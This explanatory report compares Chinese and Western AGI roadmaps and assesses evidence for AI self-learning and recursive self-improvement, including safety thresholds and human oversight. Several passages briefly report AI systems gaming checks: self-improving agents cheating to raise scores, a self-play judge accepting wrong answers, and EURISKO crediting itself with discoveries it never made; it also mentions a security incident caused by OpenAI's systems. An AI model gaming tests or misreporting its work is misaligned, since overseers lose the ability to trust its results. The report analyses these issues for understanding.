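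However, nobody knows the route to AGI. Liang told investors that discussing DeepSeek's product lines or path to revenue with him at any time in the past three years would have been a waste of time, because the future was impossible to foresee. He was talking about business, but his research has been hard to predict too. His three bets in 2024 included multimodality, which he no longer treats as a main line of research, but not chain of thought or agents, which he later called the main steps of 2025 and 2026. A company that had turned those bets into levels would have had to rewrite them within two years, as Zhipu in effect did with its own.

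A fixed order can also narrow research. DeepSeek tries to leave its staff half of their working time for projects they choose. If managers judged each project by whether it led to the next level, a researcher with an unusual idea about memory would find it harder to justify spending a month on it. Publishing stages doesn't necessarily have this effect. A paper on self-improvement, written with ByteDance's participation, sets out five stages, but a research paper doesn't determine what a company's staff work on.

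A weaker objection to numbered levels, which follows from Yao's view, is that progress is gradual. Schools divide children into years even though children grow gradually, and these somewhat arbitrary divisions are useful as long as everyone knows where the lines are.

These objections apply more to promising the order in which capabilities will arrive than to publishing tests for them. Without predicting what comes next, DeepSeek could say, for example, how many corrections an agent would have to remember after a month of office work before the company considered continual learning solved.

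## How the Chinese stages compare with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The Chinese roadmaps match OpenAI's five levels most closely at the lower end. In the table below, a match is close if two stages describe roughly the same ability, and partial if they share only part of that ability or place it at a different point in the order. The StepFun column uses Jiang Daxin's three phases because his other sequence ranks types of models.

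| OpenAI's level | Zhipu, 2024 | Zhipu, 2026 | Alibaba | StepFun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Close: language | Close: Chat | Partial: emergence of intelligence | Absent |
| 2. Reasoners | Close: complex problems | Absent | Partial: emergence of intelligence | Partial: summarizing the world |
| 3. Agents | Partial: tool use | Close: Agent | Close: autonomous action | Partial: exploring the world |
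| 4. Innovators | Partial: surpassing people | Absent | Partial: self-iteration | Partial: summarizing the world |
| 5. Organisations | Absent | Partial: Autonomous AI | Absent | Absent |
| Not on OpenAI's list | Self-learning | Coding, Co-work | Self-learning, within self-iteration | Simulating the world |

All five close matches are in OpenAI's first three levels, and StepFun has none. Several of the partial matches are open to argument.

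Zhang Fan's tool-use stage only partly matches OpenAI's agent stage because it requires much less. A model can meet it with one function call to look up tomorrow's weather, whereas OpenAI's agent acts on a user's behalf for several days. Zhipu's 2026 Agent stage is closer to OpenAI's because it requires long-horizon planning and recovery from errors.

Alibaba's last stage, self-iteration, probably doesn't match OpenAI's fourth level, innovators. Eddie Wu expects ASI to supply super scientists, but OpenAI's fourth level requires only that AI can aid in invention. A model that suggests a new battery material for a chemist to test is assisting her, which would put it in Alibaba's middle stage. Even an AI that did all the work of a company could belong there, as long as people set its goals. On that reading, Alibaba's last stage is more advanced than any of OpenAI's levels.

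Zhipu's Autonomous AI and OpenAI's organisations level both involve work that continues without a supervisor. But a model could handle a shop's payments unsupervised for years without doing the buying, marketing and hiring that keep the shop open. The meaning of Zhipu's level is also not entirely clear. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, went through the company's levels at a results meeting in August 2026, and Ke Yang's report of the meeting gives the top one in Chinese as "self-evolving AI", which would make it similar to the self-learning level from 2024. The table follows the company's written definition, which mentions only long operation without human supervision.

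StepFun's last phase appears twice because StepFun and Zhipu placed OpenAI's o1 at different stages. Jiang used the model to illustrate summarizing the world, StepFun's final phase. Three months later, Zhang used it to illustrate Zhipu's second level, an early step.

### Evidence that the Chinese schemes follow OpenAI's

Zhipu's 2024 list draws the most on OpenAI's, by Zhang's own account. He presented it as Zhipu's interpretation of OpenAI's scale, five months after that scale appeared. Earlier in the talk, according to QbitAI's transcript, he compared Zhipu's progress over time with OpenAI's and said Zhipu had more or less kept pace.

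Zhang went further in 2025 at BEYOND Expo, a technology fair in Macau. TechNode reported that he pointed to OpenAI's five levels as a clear framework and that Zhipu aligns with them. The article describes the route as running from basic dialogue to "collective intelligence", which resembles OpenAI's final level, organisations, much more than scientific discovery, the top level of Zhang's own list. Because the wording is the reporter's, it is unclear whether Zhang had moved towards OpenAI's final level or was only describing OpenAI's list. Either way, he apparently passed up a good opportunity to present Zhipu's levels as a rival scheme.

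The order of the lower levels is weaker evidence. Tang Jie's ten-year plan of 2023 already put language before tools, about a year before OpenAI showed its list to staff. Zhang's list added a separate step for hard problems between the two, where OpenAI has its reasoners. But that step could instead have come from OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024, after which any developer could see that reasoning had become a separate kind of product.

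The case that Alibaba drew on OpenAI's list rests on little more than the order of its stages and the date Wu presented them. Wu spoke fourteen months after the list appeared, when chatbots, reasoning models and agents were all on sale, so he could have arrived at his first two stages by looking at the market. Jiang set out StepFun's phases only two months after OpenAI's list. He used two OpenAI models as examples, but his phases have almost nothing in common with OpenAI's levels.

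### Where the schemes part

The schemes differ most at the stages nobody had reached when the companies wrote them. OpenAI's level above agents is innovators, while Zhipu's 2024 list has self-learning there. A model with fixed parameters could help invent a vaccine, which would satisfy OpenAI's level but not Zhipu's, because the model would learn nothing from the work. A customer-service model that learned from every complaint but never invented anything would satisfy only Zhipu's. The two levels overlap when a model invents a better way to train AI.

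OpenAI's fifth and top level is organisations, while Zhipu's is science. An organisation has to coordinate many kinds of ordinary work, such as paying staff, filling orders and answering lawyers' letters, whereas a scientific discovery may depend on one very good idea. A system could therefore reach either company's top level without being close to the other's.

Zhipu has since moved towards OpenAI's fifth and final level. In his July 2026 letter, Tang described something close to it, a society of thousands of agents with different skills and "personalities". Zhipu treats this as a research priority but has not made it a stage in its roadmap.

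Alibaba and StepFun define their stages differently from OpenAI. OpenAI compares AI directly with an individual person only at level two, while Alibaba's Wu defines every stage by AI's relation to people. StepFun's Jiang bases his phases on how a system learns about the world, not on its relation to people. A robot that worked out for itself how loose rice moves could therefore be in StepFun's last phase even if it were clumsier than a child, while a chatbot that had learned only from recorded text might still be in the first phase even if it could pass every medical examination.

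### Breadth and skill on one line

Google DeepMind's 2023 grid scores how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can handle. The other schemes are single ladders, which have to combine the two. For example, System A might be at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on one of ten tasks and the 20th on the other nine, while System B is at the 50th percentile on all ten. A ladder has to place both systems on the same scale.

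Google DeepMind's grid can place system A, which is narrow with a very high grade, and system B, which is general with a middling one, without ranking either as further along. Scientific discovery is at the top of Zhipu's 2024 list, so A would rank ahead there if its one good task were theoretical physics, even though B would be much more useful in most offices.

Real systems are uneven in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, among recent AI achievements. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that the company's agents still needed a good deal of help with everyday research. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. By OpenAI's own list,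 its systems could be at level four in mathematics but below level three in routine laboratory work, and a single ladder of levels can't show that difference.

Zhipu partly addressed the problem in August 2026 by giving different positions for coding, cybersecurity and law, in effect adding a second axis for the field of work. But the higher stages mostly measure how little human involvement the work needs, so they are more like the separate scale that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind used for autonomy than like their grades for skill.

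In Geopolitechs' interview, Zhang Peng suggested average human ability across various tasks as the test for AGI. This is closer to DeepMind's grid because it covers both breadth and skill, although he didn't divide it into levels. It is also a lower bar than DeepMind's "competent" grade, which compares AI with skilled adults, since the average person can't, for example, write a program.

### What Western laboratories have added

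OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in autumn 2025 that the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026).

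These goals cover a single occupation and have deadlines, so outsiders can hold OpenAI to them more easily than to the five levels. But the company still judges its own success, and its figures are hard to interpret. By mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but that figure doesn't measure how much they contributed. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People were still choosing what to study, which is the main task an automated researcher would have to take over.

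Google DeepMind's June 2026 report has no levels and no deadlines. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum on which human-level AGI is one point, and ask what could come after it. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI:

- further scaling of models and computing power;
- new paradigms, meaning different basic methods of building AI;
- large collectives of agents;
- recursive improvement.

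The routes can run in parallel, so they aren't successive stages. The report is more exact about growth in effective compute, or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 and spending on hardware by about 2.5, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same work to a third. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which the report rounds down to 10. Ten years of growth at that rate would be a ten-billion-fold increase. Ability might not increase as much, because each further improvement could need far more computing than the last.

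The DeepMind report describes ASI informally as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This is a little above OpenAI's fifth level, where AI does the work of one organisation. It may be below what Zhipu calls AGI, because Zhipu's "sum total of human intelligence" includes every organisation.

Anthropic has given a forecast instead of a set of stages. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that AI was already writing much of the company's code. He thought it might be only one to two years before one generation of AI could build the next by itself. That would be between early 2027 and early 2028, slightly before OpenAI's date for its automated researcher.

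### Whether the two sides are converging

Zhipu's and Alibaba's plans for automated AI research have moved close to those of the American laboratories. Both Tang and Wu now treat recursive self-improvement as central, though Tang also sees new risks for human oversight, as Li reported. Tang wrote in his letter that he wanted to let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that the speed of human engineers would no longer limit progress. His two-year plan starts in July 2026 and ends about four months after OpenAI's March 2028 target.

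Some of the similarity comes from direct influence. Tang cited DeepMind's report to support his view that the move towards superintelligence is irreversible. In his summary of the report, ASI could emerge even if no single model became smarter than a person. In the example he gave, the number of AGI copies grows tenfold a year and reaches 100 million after five years, which implies a starting point of 1,000 copies. Together, the 100 million copies would amount to an ASI.

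Tang is much more certain than Genewein and colleagues, his source. They present collectives of agents as one potential route and spend much of their report on what might slow it down. They conclude only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out".

DeepMind's way of dividing up the subject seems to have spread in China. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an opinion article from August 2026, lists the same four pathways without naming the report. Its definition of ASI is also similar, but compares ASI with organisations of tens of thousands of top experts.

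The companies could also have converged without influencing one another. Much of AI research is writing code, running it and measuring the result, so a company that has built a good coding agent will soon try using it to build the next model. Zhipu, Alibaba and OpenAI all have such agents. StepFun's latest flagship model is also for coding, but its published path still leads to a world model, so it has converged much less.

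The companies also agree less about how far to go. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision and wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It admitted that it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Tang expresses no comparable reservation about the goal in his letter, but he insists that work on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned with human interests must advance together.

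### Whether reaching a stage triggers a safeguard

OpenAI ties safeguards to risk thresholds in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, rather than to its five levels. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with "High" capability, and during development as well if the capability is "Critical".

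These thresholds have had practical effects. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and restricted work on it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. The restriction therefore changed which models researchers worked on and where, but hardly reduced the total computing power allocated to reinforcement learning.

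Reaching the intern goal had no such effect, at least in OpenAI's account. The company did pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, but it did so because of what its systems had done in a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic came closer to linking the two. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, one threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This is similar to the intern OpenAI had set as a goal, but Anthropic used the threshold to trigger stronger security and a written case that the model would not pursue dangerous aims of its own. Such policies are voluntary, and companies can weaken them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

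At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined Western developers in committing to set thresholds of this kind, marking the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable without further safeguards. But Tang's letter names no capability that would lead Zhipu to delay a release or stop training.

Zhipu most needs such a line in cybersecurity. Ke Yang reported that Tang told investors in August that the company and several Chinese security teams had found 2,436 separate flaws in real software since GLM-5.2. Of these, 1,097 had medium or high severity. Zhipu had already released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. The model may well have been much less dangerous than Astra, and finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell how capable a later GLM model would have to be before Zhipu decided to keep its parameters private.

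None of the Chinese roadmaps has safety thresholds, but companies could adopt those in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The framework has "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. Zhipu, for example, could require a model to pass outside tests against these lines before it moves from Co-work to Autonomous AI, when professionals stop reviewing its work.

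## What self-learning means and how much of it exists

Most of the Chinese roadmaps put some form of self-learning near the top, but the companies use the term for at least four processes. The first is updating a model from its use after release. The second is training a model on problems that models generate for one another, and the third is having AI do some of the engineering behind the next model. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one. Developers already do some of the first three, but there is little evidence for recursive self-improvement.

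### Four processes

Suppose that an accounting firm uses a model to prepare tax returns.

If the model learns from use, an accountant can correct its treatment of a home office once, and it will get home offices right from then on. For this, the developer needs permission from the accountant's firm to use the correction, a way to tell good corrections from bad ones, and a way to add the lesson without damaging what the model already knows. iFeng's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) explains that large updates can make a model lose old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, while cautious updates may teach it too little.

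A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the lessons outside the model. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent whose memory system changes in response to its failures while the model stays fixed. The changes affect how the agent records its progress, uses its skills and checks its work. They are easier to undo than changes to a model's parameters, but a tax model that learned this way would have no new tax knowledge without its notes.

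In self-play, one copy of the model invents a taxpayer, another prepares the return, and a program containing the tax rules checks the total. The invented cases have to be hard enough for the model to learn from, and the program has to be correct. If it has the wrong rate for capital gains, the model will learn the wrong rate.

When AI does the engineering, the model might rewrite the software it runs on so that a return takes ten seconds instead of thirty. It needs tools, computing power and a reliable measure of speed to do this, but it doesn't have to learn anything.

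Recursive self-improvement would require the model to find, for example, a better way of inventing practice cases. The developer would use that method to train a successor, which could then find an even better one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this strict definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, who reserved the term for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, rather than just its performance on tasks.

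The definition covers more than a single program rewriting itself without help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the process can run through agents, people, automated tests and data centres together, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Recursion is therefore possible with people involved, and AI doing a growing share of the work isn't enough to prove it.

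The companies' descriptions fit these processes roughly as follows.

| Speaker or company | Term | Closest process |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Fan of Zhipu, 2024 | Self-learning | Self-play |
| Zhipu, August 2026 | Fully Self Training | Self-play and AI engineering, with recursion as the aim |
| Eddie Wu of Alibaba | Self-iteration | Learning from use and AI engineering |
| Jiang Daxin of StepFun | Self-evolution | Self-play and learning from use |
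| Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek | Continual learning | Learning from use |
| Luo Fuli of Xiaomi | Self-evolution | Recursive self-improvement |

Zhang didn't describe a method in detail, so his entry is an interpretation, but self-play most directly addresses his worry about who would label data for a machine as clever as people. Alibaba and DeepSeek differ the most in practice. Alibaba has had a model run a month of training experiments, while DeepSeek's Liang says nobody has a working method for continual learning. They could both be right, because running training experiments is different from continual learning.

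*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Tencent's Yao Shunyu has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The idea is simple, but it is much harder to show that a particular system is improving itself recursively.

### The five stages in *The Last AI Built by Humans*

On 10 September 2026, 35 researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which sets out a ladder made up entirely of stages of self-improvement. They include people from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites the work as Duan and colleagues. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, one motive for building AI that directs its own training is that it might help with the rising cost of developing new models.

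The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and iFeng describe the levels in much the same way. Applied to the tax model, they would run like this:

1. AI carries out an improvement that people designed. Engineers tell the model to practise a thousand home-office cases, and it does.
2. AI diagnoses its own weaknesses and chooses how to fix them. The model notices that it gets home offices wrong and decides to practise.
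3. AI decides what experience it needs next. The model concludes that it has seen too few self-employed musicians and looks for more.
4. AI turns feedback from its use after release into lasting changes. An accountant's correction stays with the model.
5. AI changes the improvement process itself. The model rewrites the procedure that finds its weaknesses, and its successor uses the new procedure.

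AI takes over another decision at each level, but people keep a good deal of control even at level five. They can still set the objectives, protect the evaluations from interference, grant access to resources and veto a release, so level five is less drastic than the title suggests. According to iFeng, in the most radical version of the future AI would also propose the goals and change the evaluation methods.

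Duan and colleagues sorted 491 papers into their levels. They put 75.4%, or about 370, at levels one and two and only 5.9%, or 29, at level five. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* explains, they distinguish "structural" from "effective" level five. A system is structurally at level five if its successors inherit and use a changed improvement process. It is effectively there only if the successors are also better when budgets are comparable and the assessment is independent. A paper can therefore be at level five without having produced a system that keeps getting better. The researchers consider it an open question whether systems can improve reliably over many generations.

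This distinction is the most useful part of the scheme, and none of the company roadmaps has an equivalent. Zhipu's 2024 list, for example, has a single level for self-learning, which could cover everything from a model practising on assigned problems to one redesigning its own training.

The levels are less convincing as a sequence. Cursor's retraining on user data, which Yao cited as self-learning, followed a procedure that people had designed. It used feedback gathered after release, as at level four, but people still made the decisions, as at level one.

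The ladder also measures control, not speed. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's safety framework treats fully automated AI research as a critical risk, and one sign of it is sustained progress between model generations at five times the 2024 pace. A level-two system might speed up research that much if it were good enough at fixing its weaknesses, while a level-five system might take years to find one improvement, so a regulator who looked only at the level could worry about the wrong system.

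Duan and colleagues think coding is the clearest route, because tests give immediate feedback on software changes. Feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. Zhipu chose coding for the same reason, and its best evidence of self-improvement comes from its coding work.

### Zhipu's "smallest loop"

On 17 September 2026, Tang Jie wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest version of the loop already existed. His evidence was that Zhipu had moved GLM-5.3-Flash, its cheaper model, onto Chinese-made chips in two weeks, and that the throughput of its inference system, the software that runs a trained model for users, had since risen to 3.2 times its initial level. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had done most of the work, as Yicai (第一财经, 2026) reported in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*.

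Zhipu had claimed less in its interim results three weeks earlier, saying that the agent "assisted engineers" in finding bottlenecks and in writing and improving operators, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip. The company said this had halved operator development time. Both accounts may be true, since an agent can write most of the code while engineers make most of the decisions. Zhipu also said in one place that performance had tripled and in another that it had improved by 300%, which would strictly mean it had quadrupled. Tang's figure suggests the company meant tripled.

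Tang's post explained why agents get stuck, according to iFeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). He said they can usually write the code but often don't know why the result got worse. An agent that learns only that the system has slowed by 20% doesn't know which part is at fault or what to measure next. A full test also takes hours, so trying changes one after another is very slow.

Zhipu's team therefore built tools that gave the agent what Tang called dense feedback. The agent could check whether a calculation was right, what was taking up time, and which option was faster under which conditions. Each piece of feedback had to use few resources to produce, concern a specific part of the system and be objectively verifiable. In one case, the agent followed a chain of calls between two programming languages and found that part of the software never released a lock, which kept data transfers from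 overlapping with other work. Fixing this cut the transfer overhead from more than 30% to less than 1%. In another, it found that an operator was doing the same calculation four times, and rewrote it to run 1.71 times as fast.

This is good AI-assisted engineering, but it is not a closed loop. Tang said people still set the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change. Zhipu likewise said in its results that "a large number of engineers still stand in this loop".

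The larger gap is that the work didn't make GLM-5.3 a better engineer. The agent ran on GLM-5.3 and improved the system that serves the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash. This benefited Flash's users but made neither model more capable. Faster inference could help train the next model, because reinforcement learning requires a model to make many attempts. How much it helps depends on what else slows development. If writing operators took a tenth of the time needed to build a model, halving the time spent on operators would shorten development by only 5%.

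Tang suggested a second connection that seems more promising. Each engineering task the agent completes comes with checks, so Zhipu can use the task to train the agent's successors. If that works, the next model should be better at the work that improves the system.

Zhipu already builds some of its training tasks with agents. Research agents study real jobs and turn work that would take a senior engineer several days into practice tasks. Other agents try each task to make sure it has a solution. The automatic checker is written without access to the right answer, and Zhipu studies the attempts for shortcuts, such as ways to pass the check without doing the job. The checker must also pass tests, including one where an agent does nothing and the checker should fail it.

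Some evidence suggests that this kind of practice works. GLM-5.3's better coding results came from extra post-training that relied on a larger set of long tasks. But Zhipu has not shown that GLM-5.3 builds better tasks than GLM-5.2 did, which recursion would require. The company also said that building the tasks still takes considerable human intervention.

Zhipu nevertheless raised 33.5 billion yuan in September and assigned 60% of it to what it calls recursive self-improvement, according to iFeng. That is about 20 billion yuan, more than nine times what the company spent on research and development in the first half of the year. Its definition covers data that models generate, training environments that agents build and infrastructure that AI improves. All three can be useful without any recursion, so the label is a poor guide to what the money will achieve.

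Tang has argued that AI able to improve its own development could transform research but would create new risks for human oversight, as Li reported in November. Zhipu's procedure of reviewing every high-risk change works only if somebody can tell which changes are high-risk, and that gets harder as the agent makes more changes and engineers understand fewer of them. Changes to how quickly a model runs are fairly easy to reverse, but the effects of a change to what it learns may not appear until much later, when other changes depend on it.

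### What the experiments have shown

Other developers and researchers have gone further than Zhipu in some respects. Wang Lingyi (王零壹, 2026) collects many of the results in a Huxiu review, *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？*. The first three experiments below come from that review and the fourth from iFeng.

| Experiment | What the AI changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE | The software, tools and memory around a fixed model | Score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose from 60.0% to 85.6% |
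| AIDE² | The software around a fixed model | Seven improvements in eight days without supervision |
| Self-Rewriting | The parameters of a model with 27 billion of them | Score on unseen mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points |
| Anthropic's alignment test | The training of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Score on set safety tests came close to that of the released version |

ELITE is closest to learning from use. A gain of 25.6 points with the same underlying model is very large and suggests developers could get much more out of the models they already have. The approach is limited, though, because better notes can't make up for every gap in the model's understanding.

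Self-Rewriting is closer to what most people imagine self-learning to be. The model edited its own parameters directly and improved over eight successive rounds. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7% to 70%. But smaller models gained nothing from the method or got worse, so it may depend on abilities that only larger models have.

In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 5 improved Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It tried more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours and ended up using only around 2,400 training examples. However, people had chosen the goal and the tests, and nobody showed that the improved Opus was better at improving AI models.

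Successive gains, as in AIDE² and Self-Rewriting, amount to acceleration only if each round adds more than the last. If the first round adds 10 points to a score and each later round adds 60% as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 and so on. Every round improves the system, but the total gain never exceeds 25 points (10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25).

The best way to find out whether a system has become better at improving is the swap test described in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). Researchers give the old and new versions of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. Zhipu could do this fairly easily by giving GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 the same untuned inference system and two weeks each.

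Few researchers have demonstrated recursive self-improvement. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies in which researchers described their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to choose the changes, and 22% checked the results of two or more runs of the whole process. In 26 studies, researchers claimed to have a better improver, but only four compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and on the same budget.

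AIDE²'s improvements also helped on tasks it had not seen, and it cheated less often to raise its score, so the improvements were not just a product of the tests. But Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that there is no evidence the seventh version was better than the first at improving another system.

Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reasonably concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that researchers have not established that this accelerates reliably.

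Evidence from inside companies is mostly about how much engineering AI does. According to Wang, AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve very little human interaction. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, reports the developers' ratings of how independently AI worked on the project's tasks. At level four, AI plans and carries out work towards goals that people set, and at level five it also chooses the research goals. Only one of 99 individual ratings was at level five, and no task as a whole scored above level four. These ratings are the developers' opinions, but they would have had little reason to understate what their AI could do.

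### When nobody can check the answer

The main objection to the companies' plans is that self-improvement stalls where nobody can check the results. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a model learning from its own output can generate endless candidates, but repetition alone doesn't show which are better, so the model needs an external check, such as a rule, a measurement or a test.

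AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determined who had won each game. There are no such rules for scoring a model that practises writing business strategies. If another model judges the strategies, both may be biased towards confident plans with tidy headings, and practice will produce more of them.

This problem has already appeared in experiments. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the share of correct answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task. An early case, according to Huxiu, was EURISKO, a 1981 program that rewrote its own rules and learned to list itself as a discoverer of things it hadn't found.

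Zhipu's answer is to start with tasks that are easy to check and let the checking improve with the model. It argued in August that stronger models set harder problems and check solutions more strictly, which produces better data for the next model. This is plausible for software, because running the code catches mistakes that both models missed. It is much less convincing for legal advice. A stronger model would probably find more errors there too, but a contract can't be run like code to reveal the errors that both models missed.

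Tang's dense feedback is a better answer, because it doesn't rely on a model's opinion. Engineers can often break a slow, vague result into smaller ones that are quick to measure. A drug company might test whether a molecule binds to a protein before it waits years for a clinical trial. But people have to know which small results matter, and a molecule that binds well may still harm the patient. In research, the hardest thing to check may be whether a failed experiment means the idea is wrong or needs another month. As iFeng notes, this sort of judgement is harder to automate than improving code.

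Verification is also expensive. According to Wang, *RSI Tax* found that it accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement. Even an AI that could think of improvements for free would therefore save at most about a quarter of the total. Companies that want faster self-improvement may gain more by making tests cheaper than by making models smarter.

### When chips are short

Computing power is the other limit. A model may propose many ways to train its successor, but each has to be tested, and Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Alibaba's model tested new data on small models first, which saves a lot of computing power. The risk is that a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Self-Rewriting showed the reverse, working on a large model but failing on a small one.

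Zhipu replies that AI can get more out of Chinese-made chips. Its cost per token for running models fell by 80% between the start of 2026 and August, and it said that Chinese chips had become about as economical as mainstream imported ones for coding. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes a similar point about AscendGYM, which tests how well AI can speed up programs for China's Ascend chips. He considers such software essential to Chinese AI self-improvement and thinks it could make American export controls less effective.

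The reply is correct but incomplete, because better software can recover only a limited amount of speed. If a badly tuned system uses 20% of a chip's theoretical speed, tripling its performance brings it to 60%. After that, even perfect software could make it only two-thirds faster (100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67). Zhipu's gains were probably large partly because the software for Chinese chips was immature. Tang said that some operators were missing and that engineers often had to guess what the documentation meant.

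Cheaper inference also helps with only part of the work. Zhipu acknowledged in August that post-training currently brings the quickest gains, but that a model's first, very large round of training sets the ceiling on its intelligence. The company said that once post-training reaches its limit, growth has to come from the base model again. Most of what Zhipu calls self-improvement makes post-training cheaper or better. A new base model would still need many chips for its first training, however good its predecessor was at writing operators.

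## Whether the path to AGI needs data from the physical world

Chinese developers disagree about what a model has to learn from before it can surpass people. Alibaba's Eddie Wu thinks too little knowledge has been written down in most fields, and StepFun's plan for building models ends with a world model. Zhipu has bet on text and code, where a computer can check the results. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng is the most dismissive of physical data and leaves world models out of his main line of research.

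Multimodal data and physical data are different, and treating them as the same thing, as people often do, confuses the dispute. A model that reads a screenshot of a spreadsheet is multimodal, but it learns nothing about the physical world that it couldn't have learned from the spreadsheet itself. A film of a baker kneading dough shows physical events, but a model that processes the film can't affect what happens next. A robot that kneads the dough gets interactive data, because it records how the dough responds to each push. Measurements such as the dough's temperature are also physical data, even if they reach the model as numbers in a text file.

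In *AGI is Not Multimodal*, Spiegel disputes that developers can reach AGI by combining networks for different types of data. He thinks this approach misses the tacit understanding that comes from having a body and acting on the world. On his view, a model would gain much less from a film of a baker kneading dough than from doing the kneading.

### What people leave out when they write

The main reason to want physical data is that people leave things out when they write about the world. A baker writing a recipe might tell readers to knead for ten minutes, until the dough is smooth. She leaves out how damp her kitchen was, because she didn't notice, and how the dough felt, because that is hard to put into words. A million more recipes wouldn't help much, since most leave out the same things.

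At a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Liu Ziwei of Nanyang Technological University compared language to the shadows in Plato's cave, according to Zhidongxi. He said people can work out some of the world's laws by watching the shadows but eventually have to leave the cave.

If enough people describe the same thing from different angles, a model might recover much of what each description lacks, much as a CT scanner builds a three-dimensional picture of a patient from many flat X-ray images. But the model can't recover what nobody described, which for dough includes most of what bakers know by touch.

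Zhao Deli, chief scientist of Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, told the forum that multimodal models are the next paradigm of intelligence. Cheetahs learn to hunt and ants to find their way by imitation and feedback from their surroundings, without language. He also said that language models work in only one dimension, while a model of the physical world has to cover space, physical properties, cause and effect, and motion. The animal examples show that skill doesn't require words, but not that a system trained on words can't become skilled. These animals also lack some skills, such as proving theorems.

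Zhao acknowledged that physical data is very scarce. He said a robotics developer with 100,000 hours of it was doing very well in 2025, and that people were talking about several hundred thousand hours in 2026. He considered even that far too little to train a model to the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. By comparison, Alibaba trained Qwen3.5-Omni on more than 100 million hours of sound and video, NetEase reported.

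Yet a person has been awake for about 100,000 hours by the age of 17, assuming 16 waking hours a day. By then most people can knead dough and ride a bicycle, and are nearly ready to drive. Evolution gives them a head start, but they also seem to learn far more from each hour than a model does.

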